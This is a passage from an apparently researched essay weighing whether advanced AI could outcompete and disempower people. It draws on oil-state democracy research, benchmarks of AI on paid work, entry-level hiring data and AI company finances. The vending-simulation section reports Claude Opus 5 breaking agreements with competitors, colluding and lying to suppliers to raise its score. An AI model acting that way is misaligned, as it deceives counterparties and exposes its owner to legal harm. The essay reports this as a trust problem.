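In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets governments spend more on patronage and police and keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say.

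Some resource-rich states, however, have sustained democracy for decades. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and its parliament oversees the fund where the country saves its oil revenue. Botswana depends on diamonds but has held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed the whole time. Venezuela was a democracy for about four decades while depending on oil revenue. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy survive, because the rich have less to fear from voters when the government doesn't need to tax them.

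Researchers also dispute whether oil causes authoritarian rule. Bad government may instead keep a country from developing other industries, leaving it dependent on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to rule this out in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource revenues grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalized the industry, mainly in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered democracy since then.

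Evidence from within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian municipalities that received money from offshore oil. The municipalities reported spending much more, but residents saw little improvement in housing, schools or other services. Which municipalities got the money depended on offshore geology, so bad local government is unlikely to explain why they received it.

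There is decent evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, but little that it destroys established democracies. This is mildly reassuring for countries that are already democratic when AI starts to supply most of their revenue. But oil doesn't do people's jobs, so Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and even an oil-rich ruler needs soldiers. AI might remove the need for both workers and soldiers, in which case Norway's experience would be weak evidence of how well democratic institutions would hold up.

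The Gulf monarchies may be a better guide to life without economic leverage. Foreigners do most of the work there, while many citizens live comfortably on public jobs and subsidies but have little say in how the state spends its money. Their situation is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### Which claims the cases bear on

None of these cases is evidence for the capability claim, because they can't show what AI will be able to do. Horses are relevant to the cost claim and to the part of the income claim about wages. Railways, electricity and Nordhaus's estimate are relevant to whether the technology's owners would receive most of the income, which is another part of the income claim. Conquest is relevant to the control claim, mainly to what a stronger party does once it can win. Oil states are relevant to the income claim because they separate people's income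 from their work. They are only indirectly relevant to the control claim, because they show how some people can lose influence to others while the rulers are still human.

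## Tests of AI systems on paid work

The most useful tests of the capability claim give AI systems work that somebody once paid a person to do. Two well-known tests of this kind appeared in autumn 2025 and seemed to contradict each other. In one, the best AI system did at least as well as an expert nearly half the time. In the other, no system completed more than 2.5 percent of the projects.

### GDPval

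The first of these tests, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers earn $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

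For 220 of the tasks, other professionals ranked unlabeled work by AI systems and human experts. Each comparison took over an hour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the experts 47.6 percent of the time. A system as good as the experts would score at least 50 percent, since ties count in its favor, so Claude was slightly worse. The graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, which suggests that many comparisons were close or came down to taste. Although the work was unlabeled, some graders may have recognized the AI's style, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

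This doesn't mean that AI could do nearly half of these people's work. Each task came with full instructions and all the necessary files, while in most jobs people have to find out what they need to do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did worse when it was given less context. They left out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people.

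### The Remote Labor Index

The other test came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents whole freelance projects in areas including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a different stone.

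Scale Labs, Scale AI's evaluation group, reports that the 240 projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. A few large projects raise these averages, and Scale AI gives medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. They agree 94 percent of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders do, probably because most of the AI's work was clearly unacceptable.

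Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. GPT-5 was also tested in GDPval, so weaker AI alone doesn't explain why the two tests' results differed.

The greater length of freelance projects probably isn't the explanation. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a later update on the index, AI was no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Some coding and digital art that would take a person hours took AI minutes, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

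The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects require operating design, video or audio software and noticing when the result looks or sounds wrong. The standard also differs, since a GDPval grader might prefer an imperfect report to an expert's worse one, but a client can't use an animation with half the scenes missing.

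Scores on the index have since risen quickly:

| AI system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The rise took less than eight months. Part of it may come from better tools, since the last three systems had a second AI agent that criticized their work and sent it back for revision. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that testers had scored Fable 5 on only 218 projects when the American government restricted access to it. If it had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have completed 14.6 percent of the full set.

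The gap between the two tests has narrowed but not closed, since Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which may do better. The current gap is hard to judge because OpenAI has moved to a different test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments. That gain can't be compared with the original 47.6 percent.

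The results of other tests also depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. But Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best system scored only 12 percent.

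### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

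p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

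In the 2025 paper, the horizon for 80 percent reliability was about five times shorter than the one for 50 percent. If this ratio held for a system with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the formula would give:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrative. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately. But the table shows why a system that can sometimes do two days' work might still be unsuitable for a job where mistakes are expensive.

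A model's success rate can also differ greatly between tasks at its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks were in the first group could already rely on GPT-5 for those.

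OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, meaning that its estimated success rate was 50 percent on tasks that take people that long. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The longest tasks took people about that long. Once a system succeeds at most of them, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve can change the estimate a lot.

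METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

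Most of METR's original tasks were in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a horizon of a week in software could have a horizon of minutes in another field.

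METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, and AI systems did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on programming and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they can't easily do this for choosing a good research question.

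### The same systems in real workplaces

OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's own figures. Fitting a curve like METR's, which relates success rate to task length, to these two figures gives a 50 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person about two hours.

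In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that tidy test tasks are easier than real ones. But part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. The people it hires are new to each task, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the project. OpenAI's staff may also give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

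Epoch AI tried a similar experiment on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six systems, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard for an employee. A score of 65 percent may save much less than 65 percent of the labor, because colleagues would have to fix the work that didn't meet the requirements.

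### Running a business

Running a business is a less self-contained task, because an early mistake can cause trouble for months. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claude passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it paid, and let customers talk it into discounts.

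The shop did better in a second phase. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the company introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional AI roles at the same time. The improvement therefore can't all be credited to a more capable model, though an employer might not care what caused it.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The agent's score is its average result over five attempts. In a competitive version in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, the highest of three systems, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the ordinary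 version. Competition reduces the available profit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but there still seems to be a lot of room for improvement.

Later models can mostly keep a simple business going without losing track of what they are doing, but they haven't become trustworthy managers. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors and lied to suppliers. This improved its score, but a real owner could end up in court for price fixing.

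### Physical work

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI agents. The agents make all the business decisions but can't restock the machines, so they can pay the company's staff to do it. This is a small example of an economy in which AI manages and people do the physical work.

Robots are much less capable than AI that works on a computer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, where objects and people aren't in predictable places. Homes, hospitals and many building sites are unstructured in this way. A warehouse owner can arrange the shelves to suit the robots, so their success there is weak evidence that they could do care work.

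Driverless cars are the main exception. Companies now operate them on a large scale, with promising early safety records. Because streets are unpredictable, the cars are good evidence that machines can eventually do at least some physical work outside controlled settings. But driving requires only a few controls and no deliberate contact with objects, while a care worker has to handle a patient's body safely. The claim that advanced AI could outcompete humans is therefore much less well supported for physical work than for computer work.

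### The cost of a completed task

An AI system can be cheap to run and still expensive to use, because people have to check its work and redo what it gets wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries AI first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With one attempt, this saves money if

p × H > A + C

where p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, H is the cost of having a person do the task, A is the cost of running the AI, and C is the cost of checking the result.

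An expert who costs $50 an hour would cost $350 for a seven-hour task. If the AI costs $5 and succeeds 47.6 percent of the time, it saves money as long as checking its work costs less than about $160, or about three hours of the expert's time. GDPval's graders took over an hour on average per comparison. If an expert could check the AI's work in less than three hours, the best AI might have saved money on these tasks even in 2025. This assumes that the expert notices every serious mistake, and that work as good as another expert's is good enough.

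The calculation looks worse for freelance projects. The average price was $632.60 and Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, so a client who tried it first would pay freelancers about $100 less per project on average. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Many attempts cost less than that, but the client would also have to pay for checking the work.

Dividing the price of an attempt by the success rate gives the running cost of each success:

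| Test and AI system | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects, Fable 5 | 15.8% | up to $150 | up to $949 |
| Freelance projects, Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | up to $50 | up to $600 |
| Legal assignments, Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | $39.84 | $553 |
| Legal assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra | 15% | $6.35 | $42 |
| Android programming, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40% | $52.50 | $131 |
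| Android programming, GPT-6 Astra | 28% | $12.52 | $45 |

The legal figures come from Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, a Polish report on OpenAI's launch, and the programming figures come from two editions of Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). There were only 30 programming tasks, so the difference between 28 and 40 percent could be due to chance.

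Human checking can cost far more than the AI. In the legal test, work fails if it contains a single material error, such as an invented citation. At a success rate of 15 percent, a lawyer would have to read nearly seven drafts on average to find one that passed. If each draft took an hour to check at $100 an hour, checking would cost about $670 for every $42 spent on AI. Correcting a nearly finished draft might be cheaper than waiting for a perfect one, but the lawyer would still have to find the errors.

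AI can't yet take over much of the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its average matched the human evaluators' results for older systems. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the design software to notice the mismatch, and AI agents still use such software badly.

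AI systems are getting better at paid work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Prices are also falling quickly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3 percent at $2.89 a task, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.8 percent at $60.05. OpenAI made this comparison itself, the scores include partial credit, and Fable 5.2's result is missing nine tasks, but these problems seem too small to explain a twentyfold difference in cost.

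Companies might spend the savings on using more AI. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $2,400 of AI a day at public prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay public prices, and it may gain more than most companies from faster research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that many tasks already aren't worth the price of using Fable 5.2. The cost claim is therefore most plausible today for work that a cheap system can do and a person can check quickly.

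### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that scores better on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An experienced employee knows, for example, which customer always pays late and why the last attempt at a project failed. Nobody has written most of this down, so testers can't include it in the instructions.

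Testers also can't easily measure responsibility. An AI system that fails a test gets a lower score, but a mistake in a company's accounts may cost somebody money. Suppose using AI saves $300 on a task but has a 2 percent chance of causing an unnoticed error that costs $20,000. The expected loss is $400, so the employer is better off with a person unless people make such errors more than 0.5 percent of the time. Even then, an employer might prefer someone who can explain the decision and whom a court can hold liable.

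Trust takes longer to establish than ability. A lawyer can pass one test by getting the facts right, but clients also need to know that she will keep their secrets and tell them about her mistakes. The vending competition shows that a system can do well on the measured goal by behaving in ways its owner wouldn't accept. Projects that last months or years are also difficult to test, because developers have usually replaced the system by the time the results are in.

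The tests may understate AI's abilities in other ways. An employer can divide a job into parts, give AI only the parts it does reliably, and improve the instructions after each failure. The tests also measure AI in jobs designed around people, and a company designed around AI might need less of what AI does badly. The capability claim is already true of many self-contained computer tasks but not yet of most whole projects, and whether AI can do a whole job reliably remains largely untested.

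## What labor markets, firms and AI revenues show so far

If AI can already do many self-contained computer tasks, employers should need fewer people to do them. American payroll data show no general loss of jobs so far, but employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed data come from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models.

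Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

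Firms produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs over this period, and there is little sign that base pay adjusted.

Employment growth also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. In occupations where asking Claude to do the task is more common by one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ), employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. Where asking for help is more common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly more. This fits with AI replacing some workers while making others more valuable, though Claude itself sorted the uses into these two kinds.

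Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would hardly have affected the labor share yet. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore little more than 1 percent of all employment, and a smaller share of all pay because young workers earn less than average. If labor initially received 60 percent of national income, losing that pay would lower its share by less than one percentage point. The labor share can easily change by that much for other reasons, so it is a poor early indicator of whether the income claim is coming true.

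### Rival explanations

Interest rates rose at about the same time as ChatGPT appeared, and economists at Google blamed them for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). Companies were also changing their policies on remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked these explanations by comparing job growth for 22–25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them:

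| Adjustment | Gap at firms observed since 2018 | Gap at firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains about half of it at firms observed since 2018 and about 70 percent at firms observed since 2021. The gap that remains after adjusting for education is small enough that it could be due to chance.

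This is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, who are more likely to work in exposed occupations. But AI may itself be why employers want fewer graduates, since language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure.

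A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, the ages in the study. People in less exposed jobs have often been working since 18, so their employment depends less on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. This seems a good answer, although their sample of the younger group is smaller and its employment more volatile.

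The timing fits poorly with AI as the main cause. Employ America, a research and advocacy group, points out that recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other workers before the pandemic, and that the gap began to widen in early 2021. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The Stanford team became more cautious about dates in a February follow-up, allowing that meaningful effects of AI might have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates* (2026).

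But the gap kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and the events of 2022 do not easily explain that. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, so some later decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, and they have fallen further since.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen for young graduates and also for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It adds that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. This is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the whole problem, but it is a weaker argument against the Stanford result. A general slump should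 affect exposed and unexposed occupations alike, unless the exposed ones depend more on new hiring.

Data on individual firms point the other way. The economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial software company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But a growing firm has more money for both software and staff, so AI may not have caused the extra hiring. AI could also reduce employment elsewhere if these firms took customers from competitors.

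Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in exposed occupations in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The gap at American firms is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but the effect could be much smaller than 19 percent. These data show no sign of displacement among experienced workers, who do most of the work and receive most of the pay.

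### From faster coding to finished software

Employers would have less reason to replace people if AI sped up individual tasks without producing many more finished products. Software development is a good place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record much of what they do.

The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) per developer was 2.09 times its baseline in a study by He and colleagues (2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

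A difference like this is what the weak-links model predicts. To release a program, people also have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix what goes wrong. If code and this other work combine in the same way as the two tasks in the earlier example, releases are multiplied by

1/(s/c + 1 − s)

where s is coding's share of the cost of a release before AI, and c is how many times as much coding gets done. The other work stays the same. With c at 2.8, an increase of 180 percent, the formula gives:

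| Coding's initial share of the cost | Increase in releases | Increase if coding became unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 36% | 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 47% | 100% |
| 80% | 106% | 400% |

The result matches the data if coding's initial share of the cost, s, was about 36 percent. That seems plausible, but the match is weak evidence for the model because the formula can produce any increase between 0 and 180 percent, depending on s.

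Other explanations are possible. Activity can rise because AI writes longer code or splits the same work into more pieces. Some of the extra code may go into experiments that nobody intends to release. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. If developers were using AI to put more improvements into each release, a 30 percent increase in releases would understate their gains.

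Another prediction of the weak-links model would help distinguish it from these explanations. As code becomes abundant, reviewing and testing it should become more valuable, so people who are good at this should find more work or better pay. The small gains for workers over 40 in occupations where AI mainly helps people are consistent with this prediction. But workers would lose this advantage if AI learned to review and test code too.

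### How widely firms use AI

AI use has spread quickly, but many companies still spend little on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys showing that nearly half of American workers have used it. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

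The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 grew from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 nine months later, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Some of these customers spend far more, but $100,000 may be less than the cost of employing one senior programmer, so a company with billions of dollars in revenue could pass the threshold after giving AI to only a few teams.

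A company may also pay for AI before it knows whether AI is useful. Its spending shows what its managers expect to gain, and some managers will be wrong. If customers that signed up in 2026 renew and expand their contracts after a year or two, that will be better evidence that AI does their work at an acceptable cost.

### Revenues and profits

Anthropic's revenue has grown extraordinarily fast. It rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The latest quarterly results of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are:

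| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July–September) | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Stock-market filing |
| OpenAI (July–September) | $10 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion | Unnamed people; unaudited |
| Nvidia (to October 25) | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Published company results |

Quarterly figures are usually unaudited even in official filings, but a listed company can face lawsuits and fines if it misstates them. OpenAI isn't listed, and its revenue figure comes from an anonymous Bloomberg source, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) attributes the loss figure to a source of The Information.

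Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Anthropic includes the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. If a cloud company charged a customer $100 and kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80. Anthropic's lead may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

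Their combined revenue was $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so their share is a little less than 0.1 percent. Nvidia's annualized revenue is about 0.4 percent. Adding these percentages would count some money twice, because AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips, either directly or through the cloud companies that rent out the computers.

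AI developers have so far kept very little of their revenue as profit. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, according to figures from the research company Sacra. This includes compute for training new models and other work besides serving customers, so it doesn't show how much profit Anthropic makes on each sale. Anthropic made an operating profit in the previous quarter but then spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute.

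Anthropic's reported net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through loans that lenders can convert into shares, and its debt to them rose on paper as the company became more valuable. That part of the loss doesn't show whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the AI.

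OpenAI has depended heavily on one supplier, Microsoft. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, almost half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The figures come from audited accounts leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times.

Nvidia, by contrast, kept 56 percent of its revenue as net profit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, at 74.8 percent. Nvidia's profit in one quarter was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

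This supports Catalini's view that the value of AI goes to whoever owns the scarce inputs it needs, although he expects the chip shortage to be temporary. It also fits the broader objection that AI developers have to share the gains with the owners of other inputs. But Nvidia's profit comes partly from spending that AI's customers haven't yet covered. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in the quarter, about four times what Anthropic and OpenAI received. Much of the difference comes from cloud companies and investors who are paying now for AI services they hope to sell later. If those sales don't happen, Nvidia will have profited from their mistake rather than from value that AI created.

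The developers have also promised much of their future revenue to suppliers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. At the end of October 2026, its annualized revenue was $81 billion. If revenue stayed at that rate, the commitments due that year would take up about 87 percent of it.

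OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026). OpenAI calculates this figure from current subscriptions and recent usage projected over a whole year, so it is partly a forecast.

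### What customers keep

Competition has been good for customers. OpenAI cut prices sharply in 2026 and won back some business from Anthropic, whose quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. OpenAI's sales then stalled when customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2.

Lower prices also mean that revenue understates the growth of AI use. If the average price falls by half while revenue rises by 50 percent, customers are using three times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, but customers often spend the savings on better models or longer tasks, so their bills can fall much more slowly.

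The largest unpaid benefit may go to people who use AI for free. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, so more than a billion use it for free. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI's total revenue is about $40 billion a year, or $37 per free user. If free users would be willing to pay more than about $3 a month on average, their combined benefit from ChatGPT exceeds OpenAI's total revenue.

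Free users do bring in a little revenue by looking at advertisements, but advertising in ChatGPT earns only about $3 billion a year, or less than $3 per free user. Revenue doesn't show whether people value the service at more than $3 a month. Many people who use something for free would stop if they had to pay even a small amount, while others might pay far more than the price of a subscription.

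Businesses can also gain much more from AI than developers' revenue reflects. If a law firm pays $100,000 for AI that saves it $300,000, the developer's revenue reflects only a third of the gain. If law firms then lower their fees to compete, the rest of the gain goes to their clients. Income data won't show that clients gained unless someone also measures how much better or cheaper legal services have become.

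### What investors expect

Share prices reflect expectations about future profits, so they might show whether investors believe the income claim. Anthropic would have been worth about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, the top of the price range it set before its listing in November.

Suppose Anthropic had some chance of earning a tenth of world output, or $12 trillion a year, as profit starting 20 years from now. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, those profits would be worth $120 trillion in 20 years and about $18 trillion today. Even if Anthropic were worthless in every other case, a price of $1.02 trillion would imply a chance of only about 6 percent. By December the shares had risen 45 percent above their listing price, which would put the chance at about 9 percent.

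The calculation assumes that shareholders would keep the profits. Investors might think such an outcome quite likely but expect governments to tax or nationalize the company, or they might expect another developer to win. They could also be wrong, as they were about telecom companies in the 1990s. Still, the price is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that Anthropic's shareholders will receive a large part of the world's income.

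The company's voting structure is more relevant to the claim that AI would take control of resources, because it concentrates power in a few people and gives the AI no vote. Amodei and his six co-founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, while a separate trust would elect a majority of the board.

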